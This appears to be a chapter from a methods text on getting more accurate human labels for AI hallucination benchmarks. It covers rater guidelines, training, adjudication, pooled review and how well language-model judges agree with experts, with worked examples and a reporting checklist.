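Corrections and combination rules work on labels that raters have already produced. A project can also try to get better labels from raters by changing what they read, what they have to do and who checks their work. Most of these changes aim to raise agreement, which is easy to measure. It is harder to tell whether the labels have become more accurate, because agreement also rises when raters share a mistake or when the project drops the items they disagree about.

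### Written rules and borderline examples

A written criterion gives raters a shared rule for cases they would otherwise judge differently. The protocol in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* separates hallucination from general quality, so a vague and unhelpful answer can still be labelled free of hallucination. It also covers boundary cases, such as answers that add true details missing from a short reference answer.

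Many projects don't fill such gaps. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis in which 77% of guidelines for human evaluation had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, including ambiguous definitions, unclear scales, unaddressed edge cases and unwarranted assumptions about what raters already know. The person who wrote the guidelines will struggle to notice these flaws because they know what they meant. Inflexible instructions are another of the eight, so adding more rules won't always help.

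Rules work well for disputes about counting. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) describes a protocol for marking errors that Reiter helped develop. If a report said that Boston won the rebounding battle 30–20 and both numbers were wrong, some raters marked one error and others marked two. The guidelines required two, so the researchers recorded two without having to find out anything more about the game. Some raters had not followed the rule even though they had it, and the researchers thought better software would largely prevent this.

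Clearer wording can't resolve disagreements between people who already understand the instructions. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) therefore uses rubrics to address unclear tasks and deliberation to address disagreement.

### Pilots and training

A pilot can expose problems that no definition would fix. Bao and colleagues ran one with 30 summaries of 30 passages to check that their raters agreed on what a hallucination was. Many passages were about sport and used European sports terms that the raters didn't know. Their experience of detecting hallucinations was little help, because they couldn't tell whether a summary had distorted a passage they didn't understand. Other passages contradicted themselves because of how they had been put together for earlier datasets, so a summary could be faithful to one sentence but contradict another.

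The researchers checked all their passages and removed the affected ones, leaving 800 summaries. They later cut the set to 660 after finding more passages with stray captions and advertisements. Removing the sports passages was reasonable for a general benchmark, but it means the benchmark doesn't measure how well models summarise match reports. A sports publisher would have needed to keep those passages and use different raters.

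In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules, revised the guidelines and then had five people label each item. They argue that unclear guidelines didn't cause the remaining disagreement, because all five raters chose different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because five people guessing at random among five labels would all differ on only about 4% of items. A rule with two possible readings would also produce splits of three to two, and almost never five different answers.

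Training improves raters' accuracy but doesn't eliminate their errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 raters in two rounds for *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, auditing their labels and giving feedback on systematic mistakes. The raters compared each sentence of an answer with a source text of up to 94,000 characters. After training, individual raters were right about 77% of the time, and when two raters agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

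Agreement was therefore a useful sign that a label was correct, but a weaker one than it should have been. Two raters who were each right 77% of the time would be right in 92% of the cases where they agreed on a yes-or-no label, if their mistakes were independent. With the four labels in this study, the figure would be about 97% if mistakes were also spread evenly across the wrong labels, because two raters would seldom pick the same one. The trained raters evidently still misjudged some of the same sentences.

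Two raters labelled each sentence in the first round. The researchers added two more raters only when the first two disagreed, and then another two if necessary. This settles disputes with relatively few labels, but if the first two raters make the same mistake, the sentence gets no further review.

### Dividing an answer, and rewriting it

Requiring a verdict on every sentence or claim stops raters from judging a long answer by their general impression of it. The project then has to combine the verdicts into one label for the answer. Chen and colleagues gave each answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received. This rule is common, but it magnifies false alarms. If raters wrongly flag 5% of correct sentences, a completely correct answer of ten sentences has a 40% chance of being labelled a hallucination.

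Raters who mark stretches of text often disagree about where an error begins and ends. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people correct the answers instead. They used 150 Chinese answers from the 14-language competition in locating hallucinations, whose raters had marked the errors. Forty new participants rewrote 15 answers each, with instructions to fix anything false, keep the original structure and style, and avoid copying from their search tool. A word processor recorded the changes, and the researchers treated deleted text as hallucinated. Four people rewrote each answer, two with Google and two with GPT-4o. The choice of tool made no significant difference to how long they took or how much they deleted.

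The table shows how many tokens (short units of text) per answer counted as hallucinated, on average, depending on how many raters had to agree.

| Share of raters required | Marking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 157 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 50% | 195 | 269 |

Rewriting has a plausible advantage because a person has to find out what is true to replace a false statement. It also prevents odd partial marks. In one of the original answers, the marked text included only the first two characters of the Chinese word for "producer", and the man it described really was a producer.

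The comparison has several weaknesses. Up to six people had marked each answer, and unanimity is harder for six than for four. The people who marked errors could consult only Wikipedia. Some of the extra "hallucinations" are also side effects of editing, because deleted text isn't always false. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film as a director, then mentioned the film's Palme d'Or, the top prize at the Cannes festival. The person who corrected the title also deleted the sentence about the prize, which was true of the film but no longer relevant.

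Liu and colleagues also report agreement of 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking. Each figure is the share of pairs of raters who treated a token the same way, with no correction for chance. The figure for marking is suspiciously low, since raters who marked tokens by tossing a coin would agree half the time. Perhaps the calculation left out tokens that nobody had marked, on which everyone agreed. Rewriting looks promising as a way to find more errors, though it is fairly slow, at about four minutes per answer. A fair test of the two methods would randomly assign similar raters to each and use answers whose errors are already known.

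### Required evidence and suitable raters

Requiring a source forces raters to check claims that sound right to them. The requirement needs limits because a search can go on indefinitely. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, first-pass raters could skip a question if about ten minutes of searching produced no reasonable references. Allowing skips keeps costs predictable but tends to exclude questions about obscure subjects, where readers are also least able to catch a mistake.

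Projects should record the evidence used for each label. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* allowed raters to consult Wikipedia and the wider web when the reference answer couldn't settle a claim. Nobody systematically logged how often they did so, so readers can't tell how many labels depend on outside evidence.

An evidence rule can also penalise experts. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines hallucinations to include unhedged statements that cite no adequate source. In the paper's comparison, an automatic scorer rated a physician's answers to medical questions as considerably more hallucinated than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The physician hadn't cited anything, because doctors don't when they talk to patients, and said he would cite "med school" if he had to.

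He was writing answers rather than rating them, but a form that accepts only links would discard an expert rater's correct verdict in the same way. Experts also misremember, as the GP who defended an implausible calorie figure for cystic fibrosis probably did. A sensible compromise is to let experts answer from memory, record that they did, and require a source when someone challenges the verdict.

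Norman and colleagues conclude that experts should take part from the beginning. Their political specialist helped write both the questions and the answers, whereas the physician only answered medical questions the researchers had written. The study used 64 questions and two experts, so it illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

Researchers can misjudge which raters will suit a task. Liu and colleagues predicted that participants with a computing background would find more hallucinations, but this group deleted an average of 3,246 tokens over 15 answers, while the other participants deleted 4,068. The researchers suggest that most of the others had studied humanities, and many of the questions were about history or art. Heavier editing could also explain the difference.

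Subject experts are expensive. *Beyond Majority Vote* paid its general practitioners $130 an hour, while the suggested rate for its fact-checkers was $30. A project with a limited budget could send claims that anyone can look up to fact-checkers and save the experts for claims that need interpretation.

### Separate fields, and permission not to answer

A single "hallucination" label combines several questions. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) separated them in *FactPICO*, where two senior medical students rated plain-language summaries of clinical trials. The students first decided whether a sentence was the model's addition and then whether the added text was correct. Kappa was 0.65 for the first question and 0.86 for the second, although the second figure covers only the 48 passages that both students had identified as additions. A single label would have hidden that they disagreed more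 about whether text was an addition than about whether it was correct.

The students also explained their ratings. One passed a summary's description of the treatment even though it left out a drug that patients had received with the others, commenting that the omission "doesn't seem very important". Without the comment, readers could not tell this rating from one given to a perfect description.

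Severity and certainty should each have their own field. First-pass raters in *Beyond Majority Vote* could record that a passage had the wrong level of certainty, as in "Normal body temperature is always 98.6F", or misrepresented a risk, for example by listing the rare Kawasaki disease among common causes of a rash with fever. They could also record that medical sources disagree, as they do about how long flu viruses survive on surfaces. Cecil and Freedman later merged most of these fields into one yes-or-no label. Starting with detailed labels makes this possible, whereas splitting a single label later would require rating the items again.

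An "I cannot judge" option is useful for the same reason. Fact-checkers in that study initially chose to do more research on 35% of passages. The GPs' form removed a similar option once they had seen earlier comments, which may be one reason nearly all the passages they had felt unable to judge were eventually labelled as errors.

Raters can use the "can't judge" option to avoid difficult work. Leaving out the unjudged answers also makes raters appear to agree more than they do. If raters find 10 errors in 100 answers, pass 80 and can't judge the other 10, the error rate is 11% without the unjudged answers, but could be anywhere from 10% to 20% with them. Reporting that range is more honest than choosing one figure.

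### Does discussion correct mistakes or produce conformity?

Bao and colleagues had their raters work in two rounds. In the first, the raters labelled summaries independently, and agreement was sometimes as low as zero. In the second, they discussed their disagreements and were encouraged to keep their original labels if they were confident. Agreement rose to alphas between 0.58 and 0.75.

The researchers take the low initial agreement as a sign that even experienced professionals miss hallucinations. If they are right, agreement rose after discussion mostly because one rater pointed out an unsupported phrase that the other had missed. But agreement would also rise if less confident raters gave in to more confident ones, so the rise alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

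New items that nobody has discussed provide a better test, and *FactPICO* used some. The two students agreed poorly at first, so the researchers clarified the instructions and had them rate the first 30 summaries again, along with 30 new ones. The students still disagreed a lot about how well the summaries described each trial's participants and outcomes. They discussed the worst disagreements from the second batch and reached a consensus, then independently re-rated the earlier summaries and rated 15 new ones. The table gives Randolph's kappa, which assumes that every label is equally likely by chance.

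| What the summary described | All 75 summaries | 15 new summaries |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Treatment | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Comparison treatment | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Outcome measured | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The higher agreement on new summaries suggests that the students had learned to apply the rules more similarly, as Joseph and colleagues conclude. Giving in to a colleague about one summary wouldn't make two people agree about another. Still, with only 15 summaries, one changed rating moves kappa by nearly 0.1, and the new summaries may have been easier. The two questions that prompted the discussion also show the smallest differences. Even if the students learned a shared rule, that rule could be wrong.

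*Thomson* recommends collecting independent labels first, then discussing only selected items. *Judgment Sieve* adds that successful deliberation can depend on training people to argue effectively and on grouping compatible people. A junior doctor may defer to a consultant even if the instructions say not to. It is therefore worth keeping the labels from before the discussion and asking anyone who changes a label to name the evidence that persuaded them.

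### Second readers and pooled review

Having a second person check existing labels takes less work than having two people label everything separately, but the checker may approve labels without examining them closely. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, two trained research assistants reviewed experts' labels and explanations. If the reviewers could see the experts' labels, as the procedure suggests, their kappa of 0.92 with the experts is weaker evidence of agreement than the same kappa between people working separately.

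*Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), a grammar dataset, required reviewers to act on every existing label. Each label carried an extra symbol, and the reviewer had to either delete the symbol to approve the label or write an alternative, though a reviewer could still delete symbols without thinking. A third person then settled disputes without knowing who had chosen which label. This person could also choose a different answer or fix mistakes that both colleagues had overlooked.

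Pooled review goes further by separating the search for errors from the decision about them. The method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search systems with far too many documents for people to judge them all. *Beyond Majority Vote* adapted it to factual errors:

1. Several sources nominate possible errors. Here they were first-pass raters, a model judge and a record of which answers contained planted errors.
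2. The researchers put the nominated passages into one pool.
3. Adjudicators judge each passage in the pool.
4. Passages outside the pool keep their original label, which is nearly always "no error".

A source can flag too many errors without much harm, because adjudicators can reject the false alarms. Errors that no source flags are a bigger problem, because the reference labels will count them as correct. This also puts new detectors at a disadvantage, since finding a real error outside the pool lowers their score. When Cecil and Freedman tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had not contributed to the pool, it had 83% precision and 59% sensitivity against the GPs' labels, compared with 67% sensitivity for new runs of GPT-5. GPT-5 may be better at the task, or it may have benefited because an earlier GPT-5 run had contributed to the pool.

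A random check of passages outside the pool would show how much the method misses. Adjudicators never saw roughly 900 passages in the main analysis. If they checked 100 of these at random and found no errors, the share with errors could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 27 passages.

Adjudicators also disagree. When two GPs judged the same passage, they gave the same verdict 81% of the time. Alpha was only 0.05, but this is partly the kappa paradox again, because they agreed on "no error" for just two passages. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. One adjudicator's verdict is therefore too uncertain to treat as final.

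Earlier comments may sway adjudicators. They probably swayed some of the GPs, whose form let comments add errors but never remove them. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*. They compared the human labels on two older sets of news summaries with verdicts from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries on which the three verdicts were not unanimous. They could see the original label, each model's reasons and any phrase that a model had quoted as a hallucination. Their published percentages imply the following counts.

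| Who had flagged the summary | Summaries | Final label "hallucinated" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model, quoting a phrase | 101 | 94 (93%) |
| Only the original human raters | 40 | 13 (33%) |

The models may have been right more often. The original flags were also weak in the larger dataset, where a single expert rating of 4 out of 5 for consistency was enough to label a summary hallucinated. But a quoted phrase with a reason is more persuasive than a bare label, and the models' verdicts counted as votes when discussion failed to settle a dispute. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations could have influenced the decisions. A project could measure this influence by adding some plausible but false comments and counting how many of them the adjudicators accept.

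### When a consistent rule measures the wrong thing

One way to raise agreement is to ask only questions that have clear answers. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, where they built ReaLMistake, a set of 900 model responses for testing error detectors. They had models write maths problems to a list of requirements, check each part of a claim against evidence, and decide whether questions contained factual mistakes. They avoided tasks that need expert knowledge and matters of opinion, such as whether a summary selects the important points.

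Fourteen academics and graduate students practised before they began labelling. Each response was labelled by one person and verified by another, which took about six minutes per response. The researchers removed only 3.8% of cases, for subjectivity or for other kinds of error, such as bad grammar. On a sample of 210 responses, people achieved an average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 95.7 out of 100. Random flagging would have scored between 62 and 81, because most responses contained errors. People still missed about 18% of the errors in GPT-4's maths problems.

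This is a good design for testing detectors, because a detector whose output differs from the labels is probably wrong. But the 3.8% understates how much the researchers left out, since they had already excluded most subjective errors when they chose the tasks. High agreement on ReaLMistake is weak evidence of how well people would agree on misleading medical advice. Kamoi and colleagues leave ambiguous errors to future work.

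A precise rule can also distort what it is meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers classifying television programmes by violence focused on high agreement and achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on people's ordinary understanding when a concept is hard to define. That advice suits judgements of what is "misleading" or "harmful" better than checks of dates and doses, where a strict rule has little downside.

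Raters of medical answers would probably agree more if they counted only statements that contradict a reference, but they would then pass an answer about fever that never says when to go to hospital. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, the first-pass instructions didn't treat missing information as an error, but 22% of the passages that the GPs labelled as errors had at least one comment about something missing. Cecil and Freedman warn that tighter guidelines might improve consistency but make the definition of accuracy too narrow. Likewise, the very high kappas in *Halluscoring 2026* came partly from a dataset whose rule didn't count hedged falsehoods as hallucinations.

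If a rule covers only 70% of the errors that experts consider serious, raters who follow it perfectly will miss the other 30%, and measuring their agreement won't reveal the gap. A project could keep the narrow rule for its main error rate, add a field for "serious problem not covered by the rules", and have experts review a random sample without the rules to see what the main rate leaves out.

### A specimen form and reporting sheet

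The answer about David Sandberg shows how a claim-by-claim form might work. The answer said that his first film as a director was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, that the film dated from 1993, that it had won the Palme d'Or, and that it was a milestone in independent cinema. Raters should judge whether these claims are factually correct, and imagine a reader who wants to look up the film.

| Claim | Verdict | Severity | Stated as | Basis |
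|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was Sandberg's first film | False | Major | Fact | Credits name Steven Soderbergh as director |
| It came out in 1993 | False | Minor | Fact | Film database gives 1989 |
| It won the Palme d'Or | True | – | Fact | Festival's list of winners |
| It was a milestone | Cannot judge | – | Fact | Needs a film historian |

Below the table, the rater would enter a correction (*Lights Out*, from 2016) and note any important omission or other serious problem. Another rater might mark the third claim false because they read it as a statement about Sandberg's real first film. The form would show that the raters disagreed about that claim, though it wouldn't prevent the disagreement.

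The same entries support several error rates. Two of the four claims are false, or two of the three that the rater could judge, and one is a major error. Scored as a whole, the response counts as a hallucination. If the criterion were faithfulness to a reference containing only "*Lights Out* (2016)", all four claims would fail.

Since one completed form can produce such different figures, a published evaluation should report:

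- The full instructions, including borderline examples and any changes after the pilot.
- How many items the project removed, at what stage and why.
- The raters' subject knowledge, training, pay and time per item.
- What evidence raters could use, and how many labels rest on a source, on memory or on the supplied reference.
- How many times raters chose "cannot judge", and how the error rate treats those items.
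- How many items both raters, each rater alone and neither rater flagged before any discussion, and how many labels changed afterwards.
- What adjudicators could see when they decided, and whether they knew who had flagged an item.
- Which sources nominated possible errors, and what a random check of the remaining items found.
- Error rates per claim and per response, with major errors listed separately.

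## Language models as judges alongside human raters

A claim-by-claim form is slow to fill in, so many projects give part of the work to a model judge, a language model that labels or scores the outputs of language models. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* that labels from models cost 100 to 1,000 times less than labels from people. Model judges have three main uses, and each still leaves some decisions to people.

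| Use | What the model does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing raters | Labels every output | What counts as an error, and whether the judge's labels are good enough |
| Proposing errors | Flags claims and gives reasons | Whether each flag is right |
| Checking old labels | Relabels a dataset and lists disagreements | Which of the two labels is right |

A project that replaces all its human raters with language models still needs someone to choose the criterion in the prompt. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, model judges told to assess faithfulness often flagged answers that people had labelled factually correct. Someone also has to test the judge, usually by comparing its labels with human ones, which may also be wrong.

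### Showing the judge human-labelled examples

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, which uses a language model as a judge. To assess a summary, FaithJudge gives the judge other summaries of the same article, along with the hallucinations that people marked in them. These examples come from FaithBench, the collection whose raters labelled hallucinations as unwanted, benign or questionable.

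FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the researchers showed a language model judge nine of them with their labels and asked it about the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 84.0% and macro-F1 was 82.1%. Without the labelled examples, the same model's balanced accuracy was at most 68.8%.

FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that raters labelled as having unwanted hallucinations and 27 of the 203 they labelled consistent. This gives a hallucination rate of 58%, compared with 66% from the human labels. FaithJudge's balanced accuracy of 84% applies only to these clearer cases, because that figure leaves out another 151 summaries that raters labelled benign or questionable. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign ones.

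FaithJudge was also fairly good at ranking models. It ordered six of the 45 possible pairs of ten models differently from the raters, while an older automatic detector ordered 16 differently.

FaithJudge can assess a new model's summary of an article only if people have already labeled other summaries of that article. Tamber and colleagues noticed mistakes in FaithBench's labels, which are used both as examples in the judge's prompt and to score its judgments. Some judgments counted as errors may therefore be correct. If raters missed a hallucination in one of the nine examples, the prompt presents it as acceptable.

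### How current judges compare with experts

Model judges agree with people most closely when the instructions specify exactly what to look for. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained raters gave the same label to 95.4% of 3,864 checklist items. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians (kappa 0.85) on a chatbot's answers to patients' questions about surgery. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini missed fewer than 1% of the answers that people had labelled false in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. However, it also flagged 8.5% of the correct answers, typically because they were hedged or incomplete.

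Agreement also depends on the kind of error. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed well with a physician about invented medical entities (kappa 0.75) but less well about misapplied terms (0.42). *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge and a trainee with a senior ophthalmologist. The judge agreed with the senior doctor more closely than the trainee did on the accuracy of answers (0.79 compared with 0.66), but less closely on completeness (0.44 compared with 0.57), perhaps because omissions are harder for a judge to find than false statements.

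Smaller and open models can do much worse. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* tested six open models against radiologists. The models' consistency with the radiologists on hallucinations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and more detailed instructions helped only some of the models. In *NPCBench* (2026), which covers a type of throat cancer, GPT-OSS-120B recognised only 51.8% of the criteria that physicians marked as present.

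Larger models still have trouble with broad clinical judgements. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 score written answers to clinical cases, using the scoring rules from earlier studies.

| Cases | Best judge | Agreement with physicians | Agreement between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer | Claude | 82% | 77% |
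| Emergency department | Claude | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini | 68% | 67% |
| NEJM case conferences | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Grey Matters, on treatment | Claude | 84% | 95% |

The table overstates how well a judge would perform in practice, because a project has to choose one before it knows which will do best. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 28–30% of the time. Applying the same correction for strictness to all cases wouldn't help much, because Claude gave lower average scores than the physicians on the NEJM case conferences (71% versus 88%) but higher ones on the emergency cases (82% versus 78%).

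Judges may also be too lenient about overconfidence. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether models' replies acknowledged that something was missing. Four models acting as judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) rated between 66% and 84% of 50 replies as appropriately cautious. Two independent clinicians gave that rating to 52% and 70%. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the other clinician's figure is within their range. The test was also rough, since 24 of the 33 distinct prompts broke off mid-word.

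Afrasyab also found that judges tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked safest. The p-value was 0.04, the lowest the test could produce with only 24 possible ways to pair judges and models. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference of this kind on four of their tasks. Until there is more evidence, it seems sensible to include at least one judge from a different company.

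### Why a repeatable judge can be wrong

A language model judge's labels can be stable across runs and still be wrong, because a judge that lacks a fact on one run will usually lack it on the next. Averaging many runs reduces random variation but does not correct consistent mistakes.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, gave three judges identical prompts to label whether answers to mental health questions recommended managing symptoms at home, seeing a clinician, or getting tests or a specialist referral. Agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.12.

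Most of the disagreement came from one judge, Llama3-ChatQA. It labelled nearly every answer as recommending both home management and a visit, so its kappas with the other two judges were close to zero. OLMo and Qwen agreed moderately with each other, with kappas of 0.48 for home management and 0.38 for tests and specialists.

Two language model judges, OLMo and Qwen, led to opposite conclusions about the same set of answers. According to OLMo's labels, the chatbot recommended a visit more often when the patient's message lacked detail, while Qwen's labels showed it doing so less often. Both differences were statistically significant, but a significance test assumes that the labels are right and only accounts for chance in which answers the study included. The researchers ran the judges with very little randomness, so repeating either evaluation would probably have produced the same result,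 even though the two results can't both be correct.

These judges had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the kappa of 0.12 measures agreement on types of advice, not hallucinations, so it is a poor guide to how well current judges agree. Afrasyab's four judges, for example, had a kappa of 0.65 on whether replies were suitably cautious.

Agreement between different judges is better evidence than one judge repeating its own verdict, but different judges can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 HealthBench verdicts that one judge got wrong. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with 28% expected if their errors were independent. "Wrong" here means different from the human label, and some of those labels may themselves have been wrong.

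### Proposing errors for experts to check

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, used AI agents to help specialists check claims in long research reports. The procedure was as follows:

1. Specialists with doctoral-level knowledge label the claims on their own.
2. An agent checks the same claims and, where it disagrees, submits a new verdict with evidence.
3. The specialist compares the agent's reasons with the existing ones and decides whether to change the label.
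4. A stronger agent repeats the process with the updated labels.

The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the rest. Specialists working alone were right about 60.8% of them, and after three rounds with agents they were right about 90.9%. The published percentages imply these counts for the first round:

| Before the review | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
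| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists usually rejected the agent's mistakes, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But the review corrected none of the claims that both they and the agent had got wrong.

The rise to 90.9% probably overstates how much the agents would help on ordinary claims. The researchers had made 120 of the 143 test claims false, so a rater who rejected everything would have scored 84%. Anything that made the specialists more suspicious would have raised their score. The specialists might also have improved by reviewing the claims a second time without an agent.

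The benchmark also shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on its evidence. SAFE, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, splits an answer into single facts, searches Google and judges each fact from the result snippets. When Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1, it labelled only 55.9% of claims correctly. It accepted only 41% of the supported claims, because the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a document. Snippets can also make a false claim look true. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), repetitive search results led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

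The researchers' checker, which searches whole documents for details, reached 83.4% with the same model. That comparison is partly circular because versions of this checker proposed some of the corrections that became the benchmark's labels.

### Finding mistakes in existing labels

Nahum and colleagues looked for labelling mistakes in four datasets in which raters had judged whether a text was consistent with a source. GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B each labelled 640 texts under four different prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. When the result differed from the original label, two of the researchers, acting as experts, judged the text again without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

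The published percentages imply that the models disagreed with about 182 labels, of which the experts overturned 84 (46%). When the models' averaged confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with were mistakes, so confidence was a useful way to decide which labels to review first.

The 84 mistakes are 13% of the 640 labels. The true share is probably higher, because the experts' review did not correct mistakes where the models agreed with the original label.

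The researchers also compared agreement within groups using Fleiss's kappa, which can handle more than two raters. Disputed texts are those whose original label differed from the models' combined label.

| Group | All texts labelled | Disputed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, before discussion | – | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | – | 0.85 |
| Three crowd workers per text | 0.07 | 0.00 |
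| GPT-4 with four prompts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Four different models | 0.52 | 0.39 |

GPT-4 appears to agree with itself across four prompts more than the experts initially agreed with each other, but prompting one model four times is closer to repeating one judgment than to collecting four independent opinions. Agreement among different models is the fairer comparison, and it is lower than agreement among the experts. The crowd workers agreed hardly better than chance, but Nahum and colleagues had deliberately recruited workers with minimal qualifications, so this result is weak evidence about trained raters.

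### When a judge is scored against labels that miss errors

Model judges are usually tested against human labels, so a judge that finds errors the raters missed will score worse for it. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 200 errors, two generalists flagged only 40 errors, while a specialist caught 180 and raised 40 false alarms. If a project used the generalists' labels as the test, a judge that flagged the same answers as the specialist would score worse than one that flagged the same answers as the generalists.

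| Judge | Measured precision | Actual precision | Measured sensitivity | Actual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the specialist | 18% | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| Matches the generalists | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The project would choose the judge that misses 160 errors. If it instead trained the better judge on these labels, it would treat 140 correct flags as mistakes and teach the judge to stop raising those flags. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, correct flags counted as mistakes also lowered the model judge's measured precision until adjudicators reviewed its flags.

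Real datasets can miss many errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, discuss RAGTruth, a popular dataset for testing hallucination detectors. When other researchers relabelled 408 of its answers, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. If the 865 include all of the original 86, a detector that found exactly the new set would have a precision of 10% under the old labels. Some of the increase may come from dividing errors into smaller pieces when marking them.

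It is harder to show that training on such labels teaches detectors to miss errors. Vectara, the company behind FaithJudge, trained an open version of its detector partly on RAGTruth. On the relabelled answers, Vectara's commercial detector raised no false alarms but caught only 27% of the hallucinated ones, as expected if it had learned from incomplete labels. However, two methods that only prompt a language model caught even fewer, so the training labels may not be the cause.

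Nahum and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they trained and tested a detector, DeBERTa-v3, on the original labels, it ranked second of nine systems. When they tested it on the corrected labels, it fell to eighth, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. Removing or reversing suspect training labels improved the trained detectors, whereas doing the same to random labels generally didn't. The corrected test labels favour language models somewhat, because the experts made corrections only where the models had disputed a label.

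A judge trained on human scores can learn the raters' leniency as well as their blind spots. Buckley and colleagues trained an open model on physicians' scores, which raised its agreement with physicians on the NEJM case conferences from 82% to 92%. But the physicians had scored these answers more generously than Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 did, and agreement with them doesn't show whose scores were right. The researchers suggest that one doubtful top score from the trained judge may reflect the leniency of the physician it learned from. The judge also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies. This is good evidence that it can replace those studies' physician raters, but it would have reproduced the findings even if those physicians had been too lenient.

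Having people review the cases where the judge and the labels disagree helps, but if they review only those cases, the judge's score can't fall. When Huang and colleagues did this for their checker on SciFact, an older dataset, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. Cases where the checker agreed with a wrong label still counted as correct.

As with pooled review, a random check of undisputed labels can reveal such cases. Yu and colleagues did this when they relabelled 2,675 RAGTruth answers. Two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 labels that a model disputed, and they also checked 70 of the undisputed ones at random. They found at most one mistake among these 70, but a sample of that size can't rule out mistakes in several per cent of the remaining labels.
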